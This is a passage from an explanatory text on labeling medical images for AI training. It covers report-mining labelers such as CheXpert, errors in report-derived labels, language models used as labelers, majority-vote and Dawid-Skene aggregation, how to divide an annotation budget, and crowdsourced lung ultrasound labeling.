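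Suppose that a radiologist writes: "Moderate left pleural effusion. No focal consolidation. Cannot exclude pneumothorax." (Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material.) The program would produce these labels:

| Finding | Matching rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | None | Positive |
| Consolidation | Negation: "no" | Negative |
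| Pneumothorax | Uncertainty: "cannot exclude" | Uncertain |
| Enlarged heart | Not mentioned | Blank |

Irvin and colleagues' program looks for "cannot exclude" before it looks for negation, because one of its negation rules treats "exclude" followed by a finding as meaning that the finding is absent. If that rule ran first, "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would become "no pneumothorax", even though the radiologist was warning that there might be one.

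To test the program, they had two radiologists label 1,000 reports and compared it with the software that had labeled the NIH X-rays. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a single number (their harmonic mean) and is 1 for perfect labels. Each cell gives the NIH software's score first and the CheXpert program's second:

| | Finding mentioned | Finding denied | Finding uncertain |
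|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.17 / 0.76 |
| Pneumonia | 0.66 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.82 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.73 |

The newer program found nearly all the mentions. It had more trouble recognizing when a report expressed uncertainty, which the older program did very badly. The comparison somewhat favored the newer program because its developers had written its rules using other reports from the same hospital.

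A standard yes-or-no classifier needs a definite label, so someone must eventually decide how to count findings marked "uncertain". According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the NIH collection often reduces uncertain findings to yes or no, whereas CheXpert keeps them separate and leaves the choice to its users. CheXpert's training data contain 4,576 positive labels for pneumonia and 15,658 uncertain ones, so counting the uncertain cases as positive rather than negative more than quadruples the number of pneumonia cases. For pneumothorax, the increase is only 15%. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of handling uncertain labels and found that none worked best for every finding.

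Radiologists write "maybe" or "not excluded" about early disease and ambiguous signs. In *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing this wording into yes-or-no labels produces instance-dependent noise, with errors concentrated on the hardest images. They instead convert the wording into a seven-step confidence scale and then into soft labels. A completely ambiguous phrase gets a probability of 0.5, and a highly confident one gets about 0.92. This retains the radiologist's doubt, provided that different radiologists mean much the same by "possible" and "likely".

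### Correct readings of a report that mislabel the image

Software that labels images from their reports could interpret every report correctly and still give an image the wrong label. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for the 500 X-ray examinations in CheXpert's test set. Five radiologists had labeled the images without seeing the reports, and their majority vote served as the reference standard. Another radiologist had labeled the Impression sections of the reports without seeing the images. Radiologists produced both sets, so software errors can't explain the differences between them.

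The table shows how often one label was positive and the other negative, with unmentioned findings counted as negative. Reports that the radiologist labeled "uncertain" do not count as disagreements.

| Finding | Positive on image, negative in report | Negative on image, positive in report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 75 | 31 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 26 | 49 |
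| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 11 | 65 |
| Fracture | 3 | 21 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 13 |

The radiologists who read the images found 151 enlarged hearts, and 101 of these were missing from the report labels. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements explained that many intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and doctors don't mention an enlarged heart again unless something important has changed. In other cases the enlarged heart was in the detailed "Findings" section but not in the Impression. A blank can therefore mean that a finding is absent, already known, or recorded elsewhere in the report, but developers usually label all three cases "negative".

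Fluid around the lungs shows the opposite pattern. The doctor who wrote the report often had earlier X-rays and wrote that an effusion had "decreased" or that a trace remained. The five radiologists, who had a single examination and no history, often saw too little fluid to call it positive. They weren't necessarily right about the patient, but a model that receives only the X-ray can't use what the doctor knew from earlier ones, and a positive label on such an image teaches it to look for fluid that may not be visible.

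Some of the disagreement comes from the labeling instructions. The radiologist labeling reports had to mark the most specific finding and leave the broader category blank, while those labeling images marked both. For a report of an enlarged heart, the radiologist therefore left "enlarged cardiomediastinum" (the heart and the structures around it) blank. This probably accounts for much of the largest discrepancy in the study, 223 cases of enlarged cardiomediastinum on the image but not in the report. The average kappa across eight findings, 0.31 to 0.43 depending on how uncertain reports are counted, therefore makes reports look somewhat worse than they are. For pleural effusion, which this rule did not affect, kappa was still only 0.51 to 0.61.

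Jain and colleagues then trained a language model to predict image labels from the text of the report. Radiologists' labels for hundreds of thousands of images would have cost too much, so the training labels came from an image model. The language model's average F1 against the five radiologists' labels was at least 0.12 higher than that of the radiologist who had read the reports. More than half of that 0.12 came from enlarged cardiomediastinum, where the language model mainly had to correct for the effect of the instructions. For pleural effusion, it scored slightly below the report reader's more favorable score.

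### Language models as report readers

Large language models have made report mining easier to set up, because a developer can describe the findings in a prompt instead of writing hundreds of grammatical rules, but they don't always improve the labels by much. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* (Abdullah and Kim, 2025) tested a small language model on 687 chest X-ray reports that radiologists had labeled. The model scored an average F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.886 for the CheXpert rules and 0.905 for CheXbert, an older neural network.

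Larger models score higher. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, gave GPT-4o German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. It got 98.6% of 61,488 labels right. But each report had 25 to 29 labels, most of them for findings that the patient did not have, and GPT-4o got every label right in only 71% to 86% of reports, depending on the hospital and body part. It was weaker at detecting uncertainty, which it found in 147 of the 238 reports where a medical student, supervised by a radiologist, identified uncertain findings. The student checked the model's labels against the reports instead of labeling from scratch, and so may have missed some errors.

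Fink and colleagues had a simpler task, because their radiologists had written the reports with a template. All the reports concerned pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The results were:

| Method | F1 | Time for 2,923 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rules | 0.81 | Almost none |
| Eight radiologists | 0.92 | 33 hours |
| Best language models | 0.98 | Typically 5 to 8 hours for models of their kind |
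| Rules, with a language model where they fail | 0.99 | About 1 hour |

At $150 an hour, the radiologists' time would cost about $4,900. They did worse than the software, but they were copying text into a form, which is dull work and makes little use of their training. The design also gave the combined method an advantage. Fink and colleagues accepted the rules' output as correct wherever it fitted the template, so the combined method could be marked wrong only on the remaining fields. An audit of 400 accepted fields found no errors, which suggests that the advantage was small.

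Language models can also check older labels. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 label 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, for 18 findings. Its labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time. About a third of the disagreements were about lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), for which kappa was 0.31. Some of the existing labels were positive where the radiologist had only mentioned small nodes. Radiologists who reviewed a sample of the disagreements sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases for lymphadenopathy and in 72 of 97 for the other findings.

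Those proportions describe only the disputed labels. On 100 randomly chosen reports, average F1 rose from 0.938 for the existing labels to 0.951 for GPT-5.4 and 0.960 for a majority vote of three language models. The gain was modest overall but large for the finding whose definition had been unclear. In both this study and that of Fink and colleagues, a label is correct if it matches the text of the report, so a model with a perfect score would still miss enlarged hearts that the report did not mention.

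### Cheap and precise annotation for the same money

A developer with a fixed budget can label fewer images or label them less precisely. Bangert and colleagues tested the first option on 15,521 chest X-rays in three classes (normal, pneumonia and Covid-19). Their program repeatedly selected images to label, choosing those it rated most informative. The model was 93.1% accurate with 5% of the images labeled, compared with 93.7% with all of them labeled. However, only 4% of the images showed Covid-19, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model recognized it.

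For *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning-Based Segmentation Models* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked ten annotation firms for price quotes. A polygon is an outline made of straight lines, and a scribble is a line drawn inside the object.

| Annotation | Price relative to a precise outline | Images for the price of 1,000 precise outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Precise outline | 1 | 1,000 |
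| Polygon | 0.30 | 3,300 |
| Bounding box | 0.085 | 11,800 |
| Scribble | 0.061 | 16,300 |
| Single point | 0.056 | 17,900 |

The researchers trained models on each kind of annotation at the same series of budgets, using CT scans of the liver, MRI scans of brain tumors and two collections of ordinary photographs. Precise outlines rarely gave the best results for the money. For the liver, polygons and quick, rounded outlines did better than precise outlines or boxes at the same budget. For brain tumors, boxes did very well once a general-purpose image model had turned them into outlines. Raising the rough tumor outlines' overlap with the precise ones from 0.81 to 0.93 brought no significant improvement, possibly because the edge of a tumor is hard to define in these scans.

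If polygons cost 30% as much when radiologists draw them, the $7.5 million outlining job would cost about $2.3 million. The saving would probably be smaller, because a radiologist has to find the tumor first, and that takes the same time whatever the shape. The experiment also left out the most worrying errors, which are overlooking a tumor and mistaking healthy tissue for one. A computer made the polygons and boxes by degrading precise annotations, so they were always in roughly the right place. The results are a good reason to stop paying doctors for pixel-perfect edges, but they don't show that someone less qualified can decide what to outline.

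## Combining several labels and dividing a fixed budget

A developer who cannot afford reliable annotators can instead combine several labels per item from less reliable ones. This helps less when the annotators make the same mistakes. The extra labels also cost money that could have paid for labels on new items.

### The error of a majority vote

Suppose that n annotators answer a yes-or-no question, where n is odd, and that each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority vote is wrong when at least (n + 1)/2 of them are wrong. With three annotators, all three are wrong with probability p³, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three could be the one who is right. For p = 0.2 this gives 0.008 + 0.096 = 0.104. The general formula is

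error of the vote = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n.

| Annotators | Each wrong with probability 0.2 | Each wrong with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 65% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 75% |

The last column describes an item that misleads most people, such as an X-ray on which non-specialists mistake a fold of skin for the edge of a lung. Liao and colleagues prove that adding two annotators reduces the error when p is below 0.5 and increases it when p is above 0.5. Collecting more labels therefore removes independent slips but makes a mistake that most annotators share more likely to end up in the combined label.

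An average error rate doesn't show which of these will happen. Suppose that single annotators mislabel 200 of 1,000 X-rays. Perhaps every film has the same 20% chance of a wrong label. Or perhaps 800 films are clear, with a 10% chance, and 200 are misleading, with a 60% chance, which gives the same average. The expected numbers of wrong labels after a vote are very different:

| Annotators per film | All films equally hard | 800 clear and 200 misleading films |
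|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 104 | 152 |
| 5 | 58 | 143 |
| 11 | 12 | 151 |

In the mixed dataset, eleven annotators do slightly worse than five, and nearly all of the remaining errors are on the misleading films. The formula also overestimates accuracy when annotators influence one another.

The number of annotators needed rises steeply as p, the probability that each is wrong, approaches 0.5. Getting the vote's error rate below 1% takes 5 annotators if each is wrong 10% of the time, 13 at 20%, and about 130 at 40%. Assigning the same number of annotators to every image therefore uses too many on clear images and too few on doubtful ones.

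If errors differ by class, the formula applies to each class separately, and *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) uses this to derive a confusion matrix for the vote. The annotator in the first section missed 20% of pneumothoraces and raised false alarms on 5% of the other films. A vote of three such annotators misses 10.4% and raises false alarms on 0.7%. In the 1,000 films with 100 real cases, the vote raises positive predictive value from 64% to 93%, but sensitivity only from 80% to 90%.

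### Estimating annotators' error rates without known answers

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. They were concerned with errors in patient records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies their model to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists assessing teeth.

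The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix. If the true labels were known, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting, and if the matrices were known, anyone could work out the most probable true labels. Neither is known, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. **Estimate the annotators.** Treat the current labels as true and calculate how often each annotator gives each answer to items of each class, and how common each class is.
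2. **Estimate the labels.** For each item and each possible class, multiply the share of that class by every annotator's probability of giving the answer they gave if that class were the true one. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.

The second step produces probabilities, so in the next round an item may count as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

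Here is a small invented example. Ann, Ben and Cara each label the same 100 X-rays for pneumothorax:

| Ann | Ben | Cara | Films | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 | Positive |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 | Positive |
| No | Yes | No | 20 | Negative |
| No | No | Yes | 20 | Negative |
| No | No | No | 40 | Negative |

The vote labels 20 films positive and 80 negative. Measured against it, Ann misses 4 of the 20 positive films (20%) and raises no false alarms. Ben and Cara miss none, but each raises a false alarm on 20 of the 80 negative films (25%).

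The four films on which Ben and Cara outvoted Ann are now open to question. For each of them:

positive: 0.20 × 0.20 × 1 × 1 = 0.04

negative: 0.80 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05

The first number in each line is the share of the class, and the others are the probabilities of Ann's "no", Ben's "yes" and Cara's "yes". The probability that the film is positive is 0.04 / 0.09, or 44%, so the majority label is no longer the more likely one. The other 96 films keep their labels.

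In the next round, each of the four films counts as 0.44 of a positive. Ann's estimated miss rate falls to 10%, and the false-alarm rates of Ben and Cara rise to 27%. The probability that each of the four films is positive drops to 23%. In later rounds it falls to 12%, then 7%, and eventually approaches zero. The algorithm ends with 16 positive films and a perfect score for Ann.

If Ben and Cara each raise false alarms on a quarter of the 80 negative films, and do so independently, they should both be wrong on about five of them by chance. They outvoted Ann on four films, so chance can explain all four.

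### When errors depend on the item

The method would go wrong if the four films showed small pneumothoraces that Ben and Cara noticed and Ann overlooked. The table of answers would be the same, so the algorithm would delete four real cases.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item of a class, that annotators err independently once the class is fixed, and that every item has one true class. The first two assumptions fail when some images are harder than others. If all three annotators tend to miss small pneumothoraces, their misses coincide more often than the model predicts, and when they agree, the model overestimates the probability that the films are healthy.

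Dawid-Skene looks very good in simulations that satisfy its assumptions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) ran one such simulation with twelve annotators, who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Two of them were adversarial, meaning wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. Without the adversarial annotators, the advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

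The gain has been smaller with real annotators. Khetan and colleagues trained models on the original crowd answers for COCO, a set of everyday photographs, with about nine workers per image. The F1 score was 0.433 with majority votes, 0.447 with Dawid-Skene labels, and 0.512 with the finished COCO labels. EM therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between majority votes and the finished labels. EM needs enough answers to compare annotators. It cannot work with only one label per item, because the starting guess is then each annotator's own answer and everyone appears perfect.

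A later model called GLAD adds a difficulty for each item. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out,

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 62% of the time when the easiness is 0.25. GLAD can therefore account for images on which everyone is less reliable. It doesn't solve the problem of misleading images, because in a yes-or-no task, a positive film that able annotators misread as negative produces the same pattern of answers as an easy negative film. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, combines its crowd answers with a version of GLAD, which estimates that 8.4% of the resulting decisions about label errors are wrong.

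The assumption of a single true class is a problem for ambiguous items, such as the dark smear that could be a person or a post. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to safety ratings of texts, on which people legitimately disagree, and found that it treated the minority's view as incompetence. A developer who wants to preserve such disagreement can train on every answer or on a soft label.

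*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on all the answers with training on the majority vote. If the statistical model describes the annotators correctly, collecting m answers per item reduces the variance of the learned decision boundary by a factor of about m when training uses all of them, but only about √m when it uses the vote. With nine answers, those factors are about nine and three. Training on the vote also makes the model overconfident. If 70% of annotators would call an object a pedestrian, the majority of eleven annotators will choose "pedestrian" 92% of the time, and a model trained on votes learns a probability closer to 92%. But if the statistical model is wrong, for example because it leaves out differences between annotators, training on all the answers may no longer bring this improvement as answers are added, while training on the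 vote still improves at its slower rate. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know how the annotators err.

### Many items once or fewer items several times

With money for 12,000 labels, a developer can label 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. When each item has only one label, annotators can't be checked against each other, so Khetan and colleagues check them against the model instead. They first train the model on the raw labels, then compare each annotator's labels with its predictions to estimate the annotator's confusion matrix, and train it again with less weight on doubtful labels. This works if the model learns the general pattern instead of memorizing individual mistakes, and if each annotator has labeled enough items for a fair comparison.

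They also prove an upper limit on the extra error that the noisy labels cause. For a fixed total number of labels, this limit is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per item and β is the average probability that the combined labels still assign to the wrong class. Raising r lowers β, because each item's label becomes more certain, but it raises √r, because there are fewer items. For a single label from an annotator with error rate p, β is 2p(1 − p). The table gives the value of the expression for very large datasets, calculated from their formula:

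| Annotators' accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |

Lower values are better, so single labels have the better worst-case guarantee when annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. They may still produce the larger error in practice. The theorem assumes two equally common classes, and the comparison assumes that new items cost nothing apart from their labels.

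In the experiments, labeling each image once worked best even with much worse annotators. Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 workers labeling CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On average, a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so about 28% of the labels were correct. For a fixed budget, their method still did best with one label per image, because each worker labeled hundreds of images and the guessers were easy to identify. One label per image was also best on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with simulated workers and a budget of 1.2 million labels, and on COCO with real workers. With ordinary EM instead of their method, however, performance on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though the number of images fell to a fifth.

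Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested a third plan on text. They labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and spent the remaining 2,000 labels on two more opinions for each of the 1,000 items whose labels fitted the model worst. All three plans used 12,000 labels, and the scores are averages over different models:

| Plan | Offensive posts | Logical relation of two sentences | Sentiment | Question answering |
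|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabeled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Labeling everything three times was the worst plan for every task and every model. The evidence for holding back part of the budget to relabel suspect items is weaker, because the gain over single labels was smaller than or close to the variation between training runs, which was about 0.5 points for the first two tasks, 1.5 for sentiment and 4.5 for question answering. Choosing the 1,000 items at random gave lower scores than single labels. Relabeling therefore depends on a good way to find suspect items, which is part of correcting existing datasets.

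### Repeated boxes on chest X-rays

Bounding boxes are harder to combine, because voting on an object's class requires first deciding which boxes refer to that object. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues, 2023) matches boxes by their overlap, starting with groups that include a box from every annotator. It discards any group with boxes from fewer than half of the annotators. An alternative called weighted boxes fusion merges overlapping boxes of the same class and discards nothing.

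Choosing between majority voting and keeping every box affects how many labels go missing. Suppose each of three radiologists has a 40% chance of marking a faint nodule. At least two will mark it 35% of the time, so voting makes the nodule slightly less likely to appear in the dataset than a single reading would. Keeping every box raises the chance to 78%, but it also keeps every false alarm. If each radiologist had a 5% chance of marking the same harmless shadow, it would get a box 14% of the time, compared with 0.7% under voting.

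Tschirschwitz and colleagues found that the way a fixed budget of readings was divided made almost no difference on VinDr-CXR, a collection in which three radiologists marked each of 15,000 training X-rays. With a budget of 15,000 readings, the trained detector's average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 13.4 with 15,000 X-rays read once, 13.5 with 7,500 read twice, and 13.4 with 5,000 read three times. Doubling the budget to 30,000 readings raised it to 14.8 with two readings per X-ray and 14.7 with three.

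Single labels did better on scanned pages of historical documents, where annotators outlined parts of the layout. With a budget of 1,922 annotated pages, average precision was 42.7 with one annotation per page and 41.1 with two. These annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance, like kappa) of 0.93. Among X-rays on which somebody had marked a finding, alpha was only 0.29. Tschirschwitz and colleagues suggest that repeated labels are more useful when annotators are inconsistent. Both results fit this explanation, but two datasets are not enough to establish a rule.

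Who does the labeling may matter more than how the budget is divided. One group had drawn 38% of the outlines in the historical documents. The model performed better when the researchers left out that group's outlines than when they left out those of any of the three smaller groups, even though it then had the fewest outlines to learn from. The remaining outlines were apparently more consistent.

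### What tips the balance

Most of these experiments treat unlabeled items as free. This is realistic for street images, which fleets of cars collect in enormous numbers, but often not for medical images. Suppose that obtaining an X-ray, including getting permission and removing personal details, costs five times as much as one label. A budget worth 12,000 labels then pays for 2,000 X-rays labeled once or 1,500 labeled three times. Labeling each X-ray three times therefore reduces the number of X-rays by a quarter, whereas it would reduce it by two thirds if X-rays were free. If a hospital has only 300 cases of a rare disease and can't obtain more, the money is better spent on second opinions on those 300.

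The best way to divide a labeling budget also depends on what the labels are for. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that a test set used only to show which of two models is better should have more items with one label each. For example, if two models are 95% and 90% accurate and 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured difference shrinks from 5 points to 3. Taking the majority of three labels per item would raise it to about 4 points, a gain of a third, but the same budget would cover only a third as many items, which makes the random error 1.7 times as large. With single labels, however, the models' measured accuracies would be only 77% and 74%, so a developer who needs to know the actual accuracy, or how many pneumothoraces a model misses, needs reliable labels.

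Developers can also divide the money between good labels and cheaper, weak ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at 10 cents and trained language models on five yes-or-no text tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture for budgets between $256 and $1,024, and only good labels above $1,024. The dollar amounts would differ for medical images, but weak labels should still be useful when there are too few good ones to train the model properly, and a poor purchase once there are enough.

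### Deciding item by item when to stop

A platform can save money by deciding for each item whether to collect another label, since clear items need fewer labels than doubtful ones. Liao and colleagues tested such a policy on their 1.0 million EuroCity Persons answers, using a program that cancels a planned answer if the annotator's and image's records suggest it will be in the minority.

The program cancels repeats only when a question already has at least three yes-or-no answers and fewer than 20% of them disagree with the majority, so five or fewer answers must be unanimous. It also cancels nothing in the first 36 hours, while it gathers data, and then updates its estimates every hour. In a simulation on the recorded answers, this policy removed 35% of the repeats, saved about 92 hours of work, and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Canceling the same share at random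 preserved fewer majority labels. With daily updates, the policy could remove only about 13% of the repeats.

The result measures only agreement with the full majority vote, which may itself be wrong. Canceling answers that are likely to dissent is a sensible saving when the annotator is careless, but when the image misleads most people, the canceled answers may include the correct ones. Canceling them also makes the annotators look more unanimous than they are, so developers who want soft labels should not calculate them from the remaining answers. Liao and colleagues note that dissenting answers can contain useful information.

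For medical work, Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, propose a method that starts with two experts per case and adds more only when the answer remains uncertain. Each expert has a trust score, which estimates how often they are right:

trust = (estimated correct answers + 1) / (answers given + 2)

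A new expert starts with a trust score of 0.5. Suppose that two experts with trust scores of 0.9 and 0.8 both see a pneumothorax. The probability that they are right is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 divided by the sum of 0.72 and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 97%. If the threshold is 95%, the film needs no further reading. If the two experts disagree, the first expert's answer has a probability of only 69%, so a third expert reads the film. If the third expert has a trust score of 0.8 and agrees with the first, the probability rises to 90%, which is still below the threshold, so a fourth expert would be needed.

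In the clearest test, on short texts about the weather, the method reached 88% accuracy with an average of 6 answers per item. Collecting the same number of answers for every item took 12 per item to reach that accuracy. At the pay and reading time assumed earlier, having three experts read each of 100,000 X-rays would cost $750,000. If two readings were enough for 80% of the X-rays and only the rest needed a third, the cost would be $550,000.

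No doctors took part in the tests, however. The "experts" were crowd workers for the weather texts and a set of music clips, and six neural networks for images of brain tumors. The trust scores come from an EM procedure that compares the experts with one another, so it can't detect a mistake they all share. If the first two experts both miss the same faint lung edge, the program records "no pneumothorax" with 97% confidence without consulting a third.

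## How often medical labels are wrong

The number of annotators a medical image needs depends on how often each one is wrong. Measured error rates range from 3% to 90% for labels from the NIH chest X-ray collection alone. Some of this spread comes from the findings, since a metal plate in a wrist is easier to recognize than pneumonia. Much of the rest comes from the reference standard, because a label can match one standard and contradict another. The standard may be a doctor's report, one radiologist, a panel of radiologists or, rarely, a laboratory test.

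### A crowd labels lung ultrasound

Lung ultrasound sometimes shows B-lines, bright streaks that run down from the lung's surface and suggest congestion. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan et al., 2024) tested whether a crowd could sort short clips into three classes: no B-lines, discrete B-lines, and confluent B-lines, which are broader and tend to mean more severe disease.

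The dataset contained 2,384 clips from 203 emergency patients at a teaching hospital. Six experts (four emergency physicians with advanced ultrasound training, a radiologist and a sonographer) each classified 393 of the clips, and their majority vote became the reference standard. The crowd trained on 195 of these 393 clips and was tested on the other 198.

The crowd came from DiagnosUs, an iPhone app on which anyone can compete for cash prizes by labeling medical data. People learned from training clips, after which the app displayed the correct answer. After test clips it displayed only a thank-you message. The clips came in random order, so nobody knew in advance which ones counted toward a prize. The app ignored labels from anyone who had got less than 80% of their last 50 training clips right. Once the best labelers agreed on a clip that no expert had seen, that clip became a training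 clip too. This produces many more training clips from a small set of expert labels, but if the best labelers shared a mistake, everyone else would learn it from the app.

In 138 hours, 426 people gave 99,238 opinions. The filter discarded almost two thirds of them and left 34,363, from 114 people. The table shows how often the crowd's vote and the average single expert matched the expert majority:

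| Class according to the expert majority | Test clips | Average single expert | Crowd's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |

The overall difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). But the comparison favors the experts, because each expert's own vote helped set the reference. When Duggan and colleagues scored each expert against the majority of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd scored 87.4% against the same references, a statistically significant difference.

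The crowd's lead comes entirely from the 138 clips without B-lines. The crowd got one of them wrong, and the average expert got about 12 wrong. On the 36 clips with discrete B-lines, the crowd made 18 errors and the average expert made 13. This gap is also within the range of chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about the overall score, since answering "no B-lines" every time would have scored 70%. If all three classes count equally, the experts are slightly ahead on the original reference (78.2% against 76.1%) and the crowd is ahead on the fairer reference (76.9% against 71.2%).

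The crowd also had the advantage of voting. Its label for each test clip combined 41 opinions on average, although random samples of the data showed that seven filtered opinions did nearly as well. Individual members of the crowd levelled off at 80% to 81%, below the average expert's 85%. It would be fairer to compare a vote of seven amateurs with a vote of several experts, but the study could not score the experts' vote because that vote was the reference standard.

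Of the 114 people whose opinions counted, 53% reported medical experience, and they supplied 65% of the counted opinions. The result therefore applies to a trained, heavily filtered crowd with many semi-skilled members, and probably not to people who take an occasional task on a general marketplace.

### What the crowd's labels cost

The prizes came to $1,100. The experts worked at an average of 3.9 opinions a minute, which can be priced at the $150 an hour assumed earlier:

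one crowd opinion: $1,100 / 99,238 = 1.1 cents

one crowd opinion that passed the filter: $1,100 / 34,363 = 3.2 cents

seven filtered opinions: 22 cents

one expert opinion: $150 / (3.9 × 60) = 64 cents

A crowd label thus costs about a third as much as a single expert's label, although a raw crowd opinion costs only about a sixtieth as much. Training the crowd also required six expert opinions on each of 195 clips, which took about five hours, or $750, and brought the total to $1,850. For these 2,384 clips, the crowd therefore cost more than having one expert label each clip once (about $1,530) but far less than having six experts do so (about $9,200).

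Crowdsourcing becomes cheaper relative to experts as datasets grow, because the training clips are a fixed cost. If the price held for 100,000 clips, seven filtered opinions on each would cost about $22,000 in prizes, compared with $64,000 for one expert. Neither total includes the app, its staff or whatever the company would charge a customer.

That company, Centaur Labs, had a stake in the result. One author worked for it, another was its chief executive, and a third was a former employee who held shares. The methods are clear enough for others to repeat the test, and researchers with no stake in the company should do so.

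The six experts whose majority vote served as the reference standard were unanimous on only 52.5% of the test clips. They agreed with one another less on the clips where the crowd differed from their majority (60%) than on the rest (89%). Some of the crowd's 24 errors may therefore be on clips that have no clear answer. Nobody used another test to check whether the patients' lungs were congested.

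### Other tasks for crowds

In *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-Line Segmentation*, Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023) gave the app's users the harder task of drawing every B-line on a still frame. Over two contests, 214 people produced 21,154 drawings. For each of 200 test frames, the researchers combined the drawings of the five people with the best recent scores. They then compared the combined drawing and each expert's drawing with the consensus of four experts.

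The crowd did better than the average expert on both measures. Its typical error in the number of lines was about 0.49, against 0.55 for an expert (the square roots of the published mean squared errors). For the position of the lines, the crowd scored 0.755 and the experts 0.643 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in the first study, the combined answer of five people was compared with the answers of individual experts, and employees of Centaur Labs were among the authors. The filter was much stricter than in the first study, keeping 1,000 of the 13,939 drawings on the test frames. The two contests paid $200 in prizes, or one dollar per finished test frame.

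Jin and colleagues point to an earlier contest on the same app, in which people sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven classes. Its reference standard was stronger because the malignant labels came from laboratory examination of tissue. The average participant was right on about 43% of the test images. A vote of eight opinions was right on 75%, about the same as a single dermatologist in a separate study, and a vote of all the opinions, about 24 per image, was right on 78%. Most of the participants were medical or premedical students, but the result still suggests that crowds can probably match single experts even when other experts don't supply the reference labels.

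*A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (Ørting, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 57 papers published before July 2018, and nearly all of them concluded that crowdsourcing worked. Ørting and colleagues suspect that the results look so favorable partly because researchers chose tasks they expected to suit crowds and journals were less likely to publish failures. The survey included no papers on breast images and hardly any on the heart.

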